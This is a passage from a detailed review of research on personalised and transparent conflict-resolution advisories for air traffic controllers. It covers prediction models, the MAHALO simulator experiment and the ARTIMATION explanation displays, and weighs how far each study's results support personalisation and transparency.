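If the participant turned right, the loss here is 0.22. If the participant turned left, it is 1.61, so confident mistakes cost the most.

To produce an advisory, software would combine the most probable labels into something like "turn right, 10 to 45 degrees". It would then have to choose an exact heading and check that it is safe. It would also have to decide which aircraft to move and when. Van Rooijen's networks predicted neither, because each picture showed the aircraft the participant had already selected, at the moment of the command.

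### Predicting commands from the diagram

Van Rooijen's 12 participants were university staff and students, some of whom had taken a five-day course in air traffic control. Each completed four 20-minute runs with ten conflicts per run. All aircraft flew at the same height, and the main northbound flow met crossing traffic only from the east. The researchers trained three networks for each participant (one each for type, direction and size) on the first three runs and tested them on the fourth.

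Simple accuracy is a misleading score for such networks. If a participant resolves 95 per cent of conflicts with turns, a network that always predicts a turn will be right 95 per cent of the time without having learned when the participant does anything else. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. For a choice between right and left, it is

MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

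where a and b are the numbers of right and left turns that the network predicted correctly, c is the number of left turns it predicted as right, and d is the number of right turns it predicted as left. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always giving the same answer counts as 0.

The personal networks had average scores of 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. If right and left turns were equally common and the errors were split evenly between them, a score of 0.76 would mean 88 correct predictions in 100.

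To test whether training on one person's commands helped, the researchers also trained five general models on random samples of everybody's commands. The personal models scored 0.08 higher on average, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 50. The gain was 0.20 for one participant, but for two others the personal model scored no higher than the general models, or lower. Only five of the 12 personal models clearly performed best on the participant who supplied their training data.

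Each general model was trained on only as many examples as a personal one. Matching the amount of data makes the comparison a fair test of whether people differ, but it understates what a general model could do in practice, where it could use all 12 participants' data. More data would probably have helped, because the networks scored above 0.95 on most of their training examples but much lower on new ones. The experiment therefore does not establish that a personal model would beat a general model trained on all the available data.

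The diagram also limited what the networks could learn. It shows the traffic at one instant, but some participants planned several moves ahead. They resolved a nearer conflict by turning an aircraft into the wedge of a distant aircraft, intending to deal with that second conflict later. The networks had no record of earlier commands from which to infer such a plan.

### Predicting the whole manoeuvre

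Guleria and colleagues wanted to predict the entire path of the aircraft that the controller moves, including its return to the route. They recorded two professional controllers, A and B, in a realistic simulation of a sector near Singapore with five crossing points. The simulator logged every aircraft's position every five seconds. The researchers compared these tracks with a run in which nobody intervened to see what each controller had changed.

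The program makes five predictions in sequence: which aircraft the controller will move, when the turn will start, the new heading, how far the aircraft will stray from its route, and where it will rejoin. Each prediction is an input to the next, so an early mistake carries through to the rest. All five models are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data.

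In one conflict, controller A turned a flight left 6.26 minutes before the predicted loss of separation and let it stray 14.8 miles from its route. The program predicted that the same aircraft would turn left at 6.19 minutes and stray 12.3 miles. Overall, the program picked the correct aircraft in 95.1 per cent of A's conflicts and 93.7 per cent of B's. Its average error in heading was 5.2 degrees for A and 3.7 degrees for B.

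The predictions of when the turn would start look too accurate. The average error for A was 0.38 miles, which an aircraft at 480 knots covers in about three seconds. That is shorter than the interval between recorded positions, and A's own starting times had a standard deviation of 1.8 minutes. A likely explanation is that some of the listed inputs describe the controller's solution. One is the distance from the crossing at which the manoeuvre began, which nearly determines the starting time. Another is the original heading of the aircraft that the controller moved, which helps to identify that aircraft. A live adviser would have neither input, so if the models used all the listed inputs, their accuracies are higher than a live adviser could be expected to achieve.

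The test conflicts also came from the same five crossings as the training conflicts, with small random changes in timing, a limitation that Guleria and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that the program can predict variations on conflicts it has seen, but they do not show how it would perform at a new crossing.

### Rewarding similarity to the controller

The models described so far use supervised learning, in which a model learns to copy labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out solutions, receives a score for each and learns to favour those that score well. Designers can include similarity to a particular controller's own solutions in the score.

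Tran, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, asked one controller to resolve 500 conflicts by dragging a turning point on a screen. The software had already chosen which aircraft would move. They then trained a program to propose turning points, with a penalty for each proposal of the form

penalty = w₁ × (breach of separation) + w₂ × (distance from the controller's turning point)

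The first term is zero when the aircraft stay at least 5 miles apart, and w₁ is much larger than w₂, so the program learns to prioritize avoiding unsafe solutions over resembling the controller. Van Rooijen's loss, by contrast, gives a wrong label the same penalty whether or not the resulting turn is safe.

Tran's team trained the program on 400 of the conflicts and tested it on the other 100. More than 65 per cent of its proposals had a penalty below 100, which corresponds to a turning point within about 10 miles of the controller's. This is a loose standard. If a controller turns an aircraft 15 degrees right and holds that course for 19 miles, a 15-degree left turn held for the same distance ends only 9.8 miles from the controller's turning point. The program could therefore propose sending the aircraft ahead of the other one when the controller would have sent it behind, and the proposal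 would still count as close.

Regtuit and colleagues (2018), in *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*, identified a controller's strategies and then rewarded a program for following the paths those strategies implied. They report that the program could apply a similar strategy to conflicts for which it had no demonstration. Guleria, however, suspects that it was overfitted to its training conflicts, because these were three crossings at fixed angles of 45, 90 and 135 degrees, in which the controller could move only one preselected aircraft.

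Reinforcement learning still needs human examples, because the program's solutions are meant to resemble a controller's. Its main advantage for a safety-critical adviser is that designers can specify whether safety or similarity to the controller matters more when the two conflict. A supervised model needs a separate safety check, which Guleria's later framework adds.

### Why inconsistency limits a personal model

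Suppose a controller meets the same conflict 100 times and turns right 70 times and left 30 times, with nothing in the recorded traffic to distinguish the two groups. A model that predicts "right" every time is correct 70 per cent of the time. If it instead predicts "right" with probability q, its expected accuracy is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

If a controller facing the same situation chooses one direction 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, a model that always predicts the more common direction will be right 70 per cent of the time, and no model can do better. A model that predicts the two directions in the same 70–30 proportion will be right 58 per cent of the time. More data would improve the estimate of the controller's split but would not raise the limit. If the controller also chose which aircraft to move in a 70–30 split, independently of the direction, the best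 model would predict both choices correctly 49 per cent of the time.

Inconsistency can also make a model's advice unsafe. A model that predicts a number, such as a heading, usually learns to predict the average of its examples. If the controller's turns in the right-angle crossing are all 15 degrees, with 70 per cent to the right and 30 per cent to the left, the average is 6 degrees to the right. That turn leaves just 3 miles between the aircraft, although every turn the controller made was safe.

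This problem matters because van Rooijen's team recommended predicting exact values instead of broad size categories. *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, a later Delft thesis, found that a network could do this accurately. A designer can avoid the problem by first predicting the direction of the turn, then averaging only over turns in that direction.

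The 70 per cent limit applies only to conflicts that the model cannot distinguish. Controller A moved the aircraft that was farther from the crossing in 432 of 612 conflicts, or 70.6 per cent, yet Guleria's program predicted A's choice 95.1 per cent of the time. Some inputs may have revealed part of the answer, but a model can still do better than always predicting the controller's most common choice if it can detect when the controller will depart from it. Most of the program's errors occurred when the two aircraft were about equally far from the crossing and A's choice seemed arbitrary.

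Van Rooijen and colleagues found that their models worked better for more consistent participants, with a correlation of 0.75 between consistency and MCC. They measured consistency by how often participants used their most common type and direction of command, so someone who turned right 90 times out of 100 scored 0.9. This measure can miss a stable tactic, such as always sending the moved aircraft behind the other, because this requires right turns for northbound aircraft and left turns for westbound ones. The correlation supports the argument that inconsistency limits a model's performance, but it doesn't measure that limit.

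One response is to separate a controller's main strategy from occasional deviations. According to the survey, Regtuit and colleagues did this with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each recorded solution to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The researchers chose the number of groups by comparing how close each solution was to its own group and to the nearest other group. In the 70–30 example, this would produce a large cluster of right turns and a small cluster of left turns, and a designer could train the model on the large one alone.

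In Regtuit's test, a controller followed instructions to switch between three predefined strategies, and the algorithm found all three. Real habits are probably harder to separate, since they may not fall into such distinct groups. Clustering can make the advice steadier and prevent the model from averaging incompatible solutions, but it can't raise the 70 per cent limit, because the controller will still turn left 30 per cent of the time.

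Discarding the smaller cluster is risky when the controller had a reason for deviating. Guleria found that controller B sometimes turned one aircraft away from the other instead of towards the other's tail. B did this when acting late, on average about four minutes before the loss of separation. A designer who treated these turns as noise would remove B's method for urgent conflicts, and the adviser would learn only the method B uses when there is more time.

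A model that matches a controller 70 per cent of the time may have more than 70 per cent of its advice accepted, because controllers also accept solutions that they would not have chosen. But the limit on matching means that a designer cannot promise every controller a model that reliably solves conflicts as that controller would. The limit will be higher for some parts of an advisory than for others, since participants in the MUFASA follow-up were more consistent in their tactics than in their exact manoeuvres.

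### A consistent controller and a flexible one

Guleria's thesis compares controllers A and B in more detail. Both knew the airspace and saw the same conflicts. The table gives averages ± standard deviations.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 23 years | 2 years |
| Conflicts resolved | 612 | 571 |
| Moved the aircraft farther from the crossing | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| Start of the turn before loss of separation | 6.6 ± 1.8 minutes | 8.7 ± 2.9 minutes |
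| Change of heading | 35.8 ± 20.8 degrees | 31.5 ± 13.6 degrees |
| Greatest distance from the original route | 10.9 ± 4.5 miles | 16.1 ± 7.0 miles |
| Separation achieved | 8.5 ± 2.4 miles | 8.8 ± 2.6 miles |

Controller A usually moved the farther aircraft and steered it behind the other. Controller B chose between the aircraft more evenly, acted earlier and accepted longer detours, yet achieved almost the same separation. Guleria considers A more consistent, which is true of the choice of aircraft and the start of the turn. But A's changes of heading varied more than B's. At one crossing, B also returned aircraft to the same waypoint every time, while A used two, so the program predicted B's rejoining point better (99.2 per cent against 93.6 for A). "Consistent" and "flexible" therefore apply to particular decisions more than to the controllers overall.

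Guleria then tested whether controllers preferred solutions that matched their own strategies, and they chose such solutions in over 70 per cent of scenarios. The survey reports that A accepted the other controller's solution only when it looked identical to A's. B sometimes adopted A's solutions when they seemed more efficient. Guleria and his co-authors ask whether conformance matters mainly to experienced controllers who have settled into a strategy.

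Another explanation is that the two controllers were offered different alternatives. B's solutions took aircraft about 5 miles farther from their routes than A's. B could therefore shorten a detour by using A's solution, but A would usually have lengthened one by using B's. Two controllers who cared equally about conformance and both preferred efficient solutions could have behaved as A and B did.

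The comparison shows that two professionals can differ systematically on the same conflicts, and that one can be much more willing to adopt the other's solutions. Controllers therefore don't all want the same degree of conformance. The comparison can't show that experience causes the difference, because A and B differ in other ways besides their 21-year gap in experience. The six other controllers in the thesis don't help isolate the effect of experience, since they all had 15 to 30 years of it and none knew the airspace. To test Guleria's question, researchers would need to offer equally efficient but unfamiliar solutions to several controllers at each level of experience.

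### Data needs, altitude and group models

Guleria used more than 570 conflicts from each of two controllers to train models that could only turn aircraft. The MAHALO team collected 36 solutions per controller in a three-hour session. This was too little for training, so the team had to build its personal models by hand. At that rate, collecting 570 conflicts from one controller would take about 16 sessions. With 16 labels for turns, 36 solutions provide only about two examples per label.

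Real advisers would need even more data to cover altitude changes. The experiments by Guleria, van Rooijen, and Bastas and colleagues left these out. Tran's software allowed controllers to change an aircraft's altitude, but the experiment used only turns. Yet Nunes and colleagues describe altitude commands as the most common way to resolve conflicts at cruising height. Other studies in the survey disagree about whether controllers use altitude changes or turns more often, perhaps because practice differs between regions.

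Leaving out altitude affects what the models learn as well as what they can recommend. A controller who would normally tell an aircraft to climb has to turn it instead, so the experiment records the controller's second choice. That choice may be less habitual, so the controller may look less consistent than they are at work. A model trained on these choices could predict the controller's decisions in the experiment well and still give advice that the controller would not recognise as their own.

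Students are an imperfect substitute when controllers are scarce. In one experiment described by the survey, undergraduates with three hours of training changed altitude in 72 per cent of their solutions, speed in 19 per cent and heading in 9 per cent, whereas professionals seldom change speed. Van Rooijen's participants were adequate for testing whether a network can learn individual differences, but we cannot tell from them how large those differences are among controllers.

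Group models need less data from each person. The MAHALO team trained one on 720 solutions and another on 1,296, which was enough for adequate performance. Guleria combined the 398 conflicts resolved by his six other controllers into one dataset because their solutions were similar. But two of the six supplied 237 of those conflicts, so the group model may represent them better than the others.

The accuracy of a group model is limited by how much controllers agree. If five of ten controllers always turn right in a given conflict and five always turn left, a personal model can predict each of them perfectly, but a group model that cannot tell them apart will be right only half the time. Where all ten agree, the group model is just as accurate and far easier to build.

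The survey proposes two compromises. A developer could train a model on a group and then fine-tune it on a small number of solutions from each controller. The developer could instead identify a few common strategies in existing traffic data and assign each controller to the closest one. This would require only enough observations to tell the strategies apart. Either approach would suit new staff, who have no record for a model to learn from.

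The survey also suggests that a language model could learn a controller's strategy through conversation. This would save recording time, but the Swedish participants in the MUFASA follow-up described their habits inaccurately, so developers would need to check controllers' answers against their behaviour.

An adviser could get the missing data by continuing to learn after it enters service, but once controllers start accepting its advice, their recorded solutions no longer show what they would have done unaided. An adviser trained on those recordings would partly be learning from its own advice, and it could appear to match the controller better even if the controller's preferences had not changed. The survey warns that an adviser that keeps learning would also need continuous validation, because the version in use would no longer be the one that passed its safety tests.

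## Varying conformance and transparency together: the MAHALO experiment

The MAHALO team presented personal, group and optimal advisories to controllers in Italy and Sweden, and varied how much the display showed about each one. Controllers preferred different kinds of advice in different conflicts, and showing more information about the advice did not make them like it better overall. They tended to respond better to optimal advice when it left about as much space between the aircraft as they usually did.

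### The design

Each controller worked with all nine combinations of three kinds of advisory and three displays. The simplest display showed only a line along the advised heading. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a short text with the target CPA, the separation the advisory was meant to achieve.

The researchers first recorded how controllers resolved conflicts unaided. In a three-hour session, every controller worked through each of six traffic scenarios six times. A scenario lasted two and a half minutes at double speed and contained up to 22 aircraft, two of which would have reached the same point at the same time if nobody acted. The researchers chose a closest point of approach (CPA) of zero so that the geometry would not favour one solution.

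Four weeks later in Sweden and six weeks later in Italy, controllers faced two of the six conflicts again. The aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees in one conflict and at 134 degrees, closer to head-on, in the other. An automated agent now did the routine work, such as handing over flights and clearing them to climb or descend, and proposed a turn when it detected the conflict. Controllers could carry out the turn as advised, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. The simulation then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advisory, how similar it was to their own solution, and whether they understood why the system had suggested it. They rated their workload at the end of each run.

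There were 18 runs per controller, so each controller responded only once to each combination of advisory, display and conflict.

Westin and colleagues count 34 participants, but analysed only 32 (18 Italian and 14 Swedish) after discarding erroneous data from two. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 participants in their abstract and 36 in their main text. The 36 probably includes everyone who attended the recording session, because the team's final group model used 1,296 solutions, 36 from each of 36 controllers. The Italian participants averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish participants 16.5, far more than the Irish controllers in MUFASA.

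The Swedish controllers could also reject an advisory outright and move the other aircraft instead, which the Italian interface did not allow. On Westin's five-level scale, the worst mismatch is a proposal to move a different aircraft from the one the controller would have chosen, and Italian controllers could not act on that disagreement. An early abstract, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, notes that outright rejection was rare in the Italian trial. If the interface had no reject button, the low rejection rate is not evidence that controllers liked the advice.

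### How the team made the advisories

The researchers lacked the data to generate the personal advisories with machine learning, so they built them by hand. According to the main paper, they looked for consistent patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict and based an advisory on those patterns. Linköping University's *MAHALO*, a project page from one of the partners, likewise says that the team derived the advisories through conventional data analysis. The early abstract instead describes them as exact replays of the controller's own solutions, as in MUFASA.

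A controller's six solutions often showed no clear pattern. A few controllers did much the same thing every time, such as turning the same aircraft right to pass behind the other at a similar distance. Most varied the aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the separation they achieved. For these controllers, the "personal" advisory may have been a solution they had used only two or three times in six.

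The group advisories came from a neural network trained on pictures of the solution space diagram. The Italian version learned from 720 Italian solutions, and the Swedish version learned from the same 720 plus 576 Swedish ones. Italian solutions therefore made up 56 per cent of the examples behind the Swedish controllers' group advice, which could matter if local customs differ. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) records that the Swedish trials took place in Malmö. CORA's developers had found a preference for altitude changes there, but every MAHALO advisory was a turn.

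The optimal advisories came from an algorithm that steers an aircraft as if other traffic repelled it and its destination attracted it. A reinforcement-learning agent adjusted the algorithm's settings, mainly the separation to aim for and how far ahead to look before acting. The agent learned to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short, without using data from controllers.

The team gave this agent different options at the two sites, so its advice differed greatly. The Italian version aimed for 6.6 miles in one conflict and 7.7 in the other. It proposed a turn of about 15 degrees only 20 seconds into the scenario, earlier than most personal advisories. The Swedish version aimed for more than 10 miles in both conflicts and gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most personal advisories.

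In the worked example's right-angle crossing, an aircraft 40 miles from the crossing must turn 13 degrees to leave 6.6 miles of separation, but 22 degrees to leave 10.7. If it waits until it is 20 miles away, it must turn 44 degrees to leave 10.7 miles. Late advice that aims for twice the required separation is therefore unlikely to minimise the detour. The Swedish advice was "optimal" mainly in the sense that it did not take controllers' habits into account.

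The researchers also developed the models separately, and for some controllers two kinds of advisory were nearly the same. A controller whose habits resembled the optimal solution would have compared almost identical advice under two experimental labels.

### What controllers preferred

The table shows which kinds of advice did best in each conflict. Distances are in nautical miles.

| | Italy, 68 degrees | Italy, 134 degrees | Sweden, 68 degrees | Sweden, 134 degrees |
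|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target CPA of optimal advice | 6.6 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Advice that controllers mostly left unchanged | Optimal | No significant difference | Personal | Personal and group |
| Highest agreement | Optimal | Varied with the display | Personal and optimal | Personal and group |
| Most similar to own solution, as rated | Optimal | No significant difference | Personal and optimal | Personal and group |
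| Average change to the advised separation | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimal 0.54 | No significant difference | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 | Largest for optimal |

The Italian 68-degree conflict and the Swedish 134-degree conflict gave opposite results. In the Italian conflict, controllers usually accepted optimal advice unchanged and made small changes to personal and group advice. In the Swedish one, they usually accepted personal and group advice and often slightly changed or reversed the optimal turn. Results for the Swedish 68-degree conflict were between these two. Controllers agreed with personal and optimal advice more than with group advice. They changed the optimal advice by the most miles on average, but no two of the three averages differed significantly.

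These average changes are small. In the right-angle crossing, increasing a 15-degree turn by 5 degrees adds 2.4 miles of separation when the aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing, and 1.2 miles when it is 20 miles away. An average of 1.6 miles could therefore mean that controllers left many advisories unchanged and made one or two small adjustments to the others.

Workload differed significantly only in the Italian 134-degree conflict, where it rose as the advice became less personal (p = .044). Even there, no two kinds of advice differed significantly from each other. If advice had no effect on workload, four tests would still produce at least one result this strong about one time in six. Response times also differed in only one case, the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice.

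The similarity ratings suggest that the preference for optimal advice in Italy is not evidence against conformance. In the 68-degree conflict, Italian controllers rated the optimal advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, which the researchers had built from the controllers' own records. This difference was significant when the display showed only a line. In all three conflicts with a clear preference, controllers preferred the advice that they rated as most similar to their own solution.

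So the experiment may support perceived conformance, while showing that the personal models sometimes failed to produce it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because controllers rated agreement and similarity during the same pause, and a controller who likes a proposal may be quick to say they would have done the same.

### The effect of showing more

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice. They found no significant main effect of transparency, meaning that responses, averaged across the three kinds of advice, did not differ significantly between displays. If anything, responses tended to get worse as the display showed more information.

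The researchers tested transparency separately for only four of their seven measures (agreement, workload, response time and changes to separation). For acceptance, similarity and understanding, they used a test that compares all nine combinations at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the advice. Pairwise follow-up comparisons found no significant differences in understanding, the outcome that transparency should improve most directly. But ratings of understanding had little room to rise. In both Swedish conflicts, the middle half of ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale even when the display showed only a line.

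The design may also have weakened any effect of the displays. Controllers met each conflict nine times in the main experiment, after solving it six times in the recording session. A controller who had read the target CPA in one run could remember it when the same advice appeared later as a bare line. The researchers varied the order of the runs, which spreads such carry-over across the conditions but does not remove it. The simulator also had a tool modelled on VERA, which controllers at the Maastricht control centre use to check separation. If controllers could use it during the trials, they could look up the separation without the diagram or the text.

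The display and the kind of advice did interact in one case, the Italian 134-degree conflict. As the display showed more information, controllers agreed more with group advice and less with personal and optimal advice (p = .011).

Agreement with both optimal and personal advice fell when the interface showed more. Westin had earlier conjectured that familiarity should matter less in that case. If so, agreement with optimal advice should have risen as controllers came to see its merits, while agreement with personal advice had less room to rise.

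Westin and colleagues attribute this to the content of the extra information. Both the diagram and the text concerned separation, and the text gave it as a number. A controller who sees only a line may approve a turn because its direction looks sensible. Once the display shows that the turn is meant to leave 7.7 miles, the controller can compare this with their preferred margin and may decide that it is too small or needlessly large. Transparency would then lower agreement whenever it exposes a mismatch. This could happen even with personal advice, if the hand-built models had missed the controller's usual margin. Group advice could avoid the problem because it was closer to the average of the personal models.

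*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* attributes a second explanation to Westin's team, that a familiar solution can be inefficient and transparency can make the inefficiency visible. The two explanations predict different corrections. Suppose a controller usually leaves 9 miles between aircraft and receives a personal advisory that aims for 8. A controller who notices the mismatch should increase the separation, whereas one who notices the inefficiency should reduce it towards 5 miles. The researchers report how much controllers changed personal advice but not in which direction, so the published results cannot show which explanation fits better.

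The interaction may also be due to chance. The researchers tested for interactions in four measures, at two sites and in two conflicts, and only one of these 16 tests was significant. If no interaction existed and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about one time in six.

### Controllers with different preferred separations

To examine mismatches more directly, the researchers calculated the average separation each controller had achieved in the recording session. For each conflict, they split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their average was to the target CPA of the optimal advice. They compared the two groups only on optimal advice.

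The clearest differences appeared in the 134-degree conflicts with the fullest display. In Italy, the median change to the advised separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the farther group, and the closer group accepted the advice more readily. In Sweden, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles, and both groups made the separation smaller. Cutting 3.24 miles from the advised 10.5 leaves about 7.3. Controllers in the farther group usually differed from the target by more than 2.9 miles, so those who preferred smaller separations usually left less than 7.6. They seem to have changed the advice to roughly what they would have done themselves.

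This comparison involved 84 tests, covering seven measures with three displays in four cases. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about four. In ten of the 11, the closer group responded better, as expected. The tests are not independent, because the same people gave several related ratings, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. A controller's usual separation therefore probably affects how he or she responds to optimal advice.

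There is less evidence that transparency exposes the mismatch. If it does, the two groups should differ more as the display shows more. The best example is the Italian 68-degree conflict. When the display showed only a line, the farther group agreed with the optimal advice more than the closer group did. With the fullest display, the closer group agreed more, although this difference was not significant (p = .094). Controllers in the farther group may have liked the small, early turn until they saw how little separation it left.

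But in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the farther group already rated the advice as less understandable and less similar to their own solution when they saw only a line. The size and lateness of the turn may have been enough to reveal the mismatch. The researchers also do not report testing whether the difference between the groups changed with the display. A difference can be significant with the text but not without it even if the text hardly changed its size.

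The separation a controller usually leaves is also not necessarily the one he or she prefers. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, the farther group's average separations differed from the 6.6-mile target by more than 2.5 miles. These averages must have been above 9.1 miles, because an average below 5 would mean routinely breaking the separation rule. Yet the Italian controllers as a whole changed the optimal advice for this conflict by only 0.54 miles on average. Some of them may have left a wide separation only because they turned aircraft late or by a round number of degrees, and may have been content with less when an early turn made it possible.

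Splitting the controllers into halves also discards information. Westin and colleagues observed that average separations tended to fall into two clusters, but in the Italian 134-degree conflict the closer group was within 1.0 mile of the target and the farther group began at 1.1 miles, so controllers just either side of the split were almost alike. Using each controller's actual distance from the target would have made the test more sensitive.

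The ratings of understanding are hard to interpret too. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, both groups read the same text with the same target, yet the closer group reported understanding the optimal advice better. Preferring a wider margin should not make the statement "this turn aims for 6.6 miles" harder to understand. Controllers may have answered the question about why the system suggested the solution by rating whether the suggestion made sense to them.

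If transparency exposes mismatches, lower agreement can mean that transparency is working. Westin and colleagues conclude that its purpose should be to help operators judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary in the European Union's research database CORDIS, supports this with a thought experiment. If an adviser works badly, controllers who can see how it works should accept less of its advice.

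In a later evaluation, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. One agent, Hawk, was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. A controller pointed out that the faster aircraft was only 12 knots faster, so it would gain just one mile every five minutes. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. The evaluation was qualitative and did not measure acceptance, but the controllers could identify which of the agent's judgements they disagreed with. MAHALO's target CPA could show controllers that they disagreed with the adviser, but it was much less help in finding out why.

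### Whether the target CPA was the adviser's real reason

The text presented the target CPA as the rationale for the advice. How accurate this was depends on the kind of advisory.

For optimal advice, the target separation was part of the actual reason, because the learning agent set it and the steering algorithm then found a heading to achieve it. A Swedish controller would probably have wanted to know why the agent chose 10.7 miles rather than 7, but the text did not explain this.

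For group advice, the network took in a picture of the conflict and returned the range of headings that best matched its training examples. It did not select headings based on the target separation, although software can calculate the separation a heading will produce. A more accurate explanation than the target would have been that controllers usually turned this aircraft this way in similar conflicts.

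The accurate explanation for personal advice was that the controller usually did something similar, but saying so would have revealed the experiment's design. The researchers may have used the controller's typical separation when they built the advisory, but no adviser had compared that separation with alternatives.

The early abstract calls the text condition "agent transparency", which suggests that the text showed how the adviser worked. Cocchioni and colleagues describe the experiment better when they say that the team concentrated on displays of the traffic problem instead of on explaining the models. MAHALO tested what happens when controllers learn what separation an advisory aims for, not whether they benefit from knowing how the model reached its advice. The text was also most accurate for the optimal advisories, which made the comparison between kinds of advice uneven.

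### How well the results support personalisation

According to Westin and colleagues, the study demonstrated that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and say the results suggest that highly personalised advice with low transparency is the most beneficial. In their view, transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. They repeat this in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023). The CORDIS summary more cautiously states that personalisation affected controllers' responses, but not always in the same direction. The survey also describes the effects as inconsistent, and suggests that small samples or inconsistent controllers may be responsible.

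The cautious reading fits the data better. Personal advice did not produce significantly higher agreement than both alternatives in any of the four cases. It beat group advice in the Swedish 68-degree conflict and optimal advice in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, but lost to optimal advice in the Italian 68-degree conflict. The results also don't support Cocchioni and colleagues' guideline that group advice brings no added benefit, because in the Swedish 134-degree conflict it did about as well as personal advice and clearly better than optimal advice. The evidence for the preference for low transparency comes mainly from the single interaction in the Italian 134-degree conflict and from nonsignificant trends.

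The personal models were weak, which makes these results hard to interpret. If the personal advisories were poor copies of the controllers' own solutions, the experiment understates what good ones could achieve and cannot show whether conformance works. The Italian controllers' preference for optimal advice would then not be evidence against conformance. Analyzing only the controllers who had solved a conflict in much the same way all six times would be more informative, since the researchers knew what personal advice should look like for them, but there were only a few at each site.

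The differences between the optimal models allow a simpler explanation of the results, in which personalisation matters little and controllers like small, early turns and dislike large, late ones. The Italian optimal advice called for a small, early turn, and controllers preferred it in the 68-degree conflict. The Swedish optimal advice came late and aimed for a wide separation, and controllers liked it least in the 134-degree conflict. This does not fully explain the results, because Swedish controllers agreed with similar advice in the 68-degree conflict as much as with personal advice. But the experiment cannot rule it out, because the kinds of advice differed in quality as well as familiarity.

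Timing may also have mattered because the Swedish optimal advice usually arrived later than personal advice, when controllers were more likely to have formed a plan. CORDIS notes that an advisory system can add to controllers' work by making them compare its proposal with their own strategy. To separate the effects of timing from those of conformance, the researchers would have had to present all three kinds of advice at the same moment.

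Comparing the Italian and Swedish trials does not solve these problems, because they differed in the controllers, the optimal model, the training data for the group model and the option to reject advice. The researchers sensibly analysed the trials separately, but this left only 18 people in one analysis and 14 in the other. With only two conflicts, it is also impossible to separate the effect of the crossing angle from that of other details of the traffic.

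Every advisory also moved only one aircraft, so a controller who prefers to turn both aircraft slightly could not receive advice that matched this preference. According to CORDIS, trying to personalise advice for such controllers may steer them towards a solution they do not prefer. MUFASA's replays had the same limitation.

The experiment also had no condition with deliberately wrong advice. MAHALO had planned to examine how traffic complexity and degraded operation would alter the effects of conformance and transparency, but the main experiment did not vary complexity or degradation. These omissions leave a serious gap in the evidence for the claim that transparency is unnecessary when the system is doing the right thing. Operators in a control room have to find out whether it is, and one way is to use a display that shows the resulting separation.

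In CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, project coordinator Stefano Bonelli reports that the controllers were open to using the system, especially when it matched their preferred solutions and did not add to their workload. They were less enthusiastic about accepting every proposal without inspecting it first.

### Trust and later research

MAHALO's research question included trust, but trust is not among the main paper's seven measures, and the project's summary on CORDIS gives no result for it. The early abstract mentions a 13-item questionnaire that covered trust along with perceived safety, accuracy and timing. Controllers filled it in after the session, when they had already seen all nine combinations, so their answers could describe trust in the system as a whole but not show whether personal advice or a fuller display increased it. Measuring that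 would have required a trust rating after each advisory, or separate groups of controllers for the different conditions.

The team also recorded eye movements in the Swedish trials, but the main paper does not report them. These data could show whether controllers read the text at all before they responded. If they did not, the lack of a transparency effect would be weak evidence about the value of the information.

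The survey covers research published from 2015 to 2024 and includes no later experiment that varies both conformance and transparency. It describes a later study by Guleria's group that compared conformal advice, advice optimal for travel time, and a balance between the two. Controllers favoured the conformal advice, closely followed by the balanced advice, and accepted the optimal advice less. This agrees with MAHALO's result for the Swedish 134-degree conflict but disagrees with its result for the Italian 68-degree conflict. As the survey describes it, the study varied only the advice, so it does not test whether a more transparent display would have changed this ranking.

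## Comparing ways to explain an advisory: ARTIMATION and TAPAS

MAHALO's fullest display showed controllers the traffic constraints and the separation an advisory aimed for, but not the alternatives the adviser had considered. ARTIMATION, a SESAR project that ran from 2021 to 2022, did show them some of the alternatives its software had considered. TAPAS, another SESAR project, explained its software's decisions to staff who planned traffic a day ahead, but not to controllers resolving live conflicts. In both projects, experienced staff mostly wanted a good solution and a view of its consequences, and were less interested in how the software had found it.

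### Three displays of the same solution

ARTIMATION's adviser was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a set of flight paths for the aircraft in the conflict. The algorithm scores candidates on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many orders the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best ones, alters and recombines them, and scores the results again. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of presenting the best candidate.

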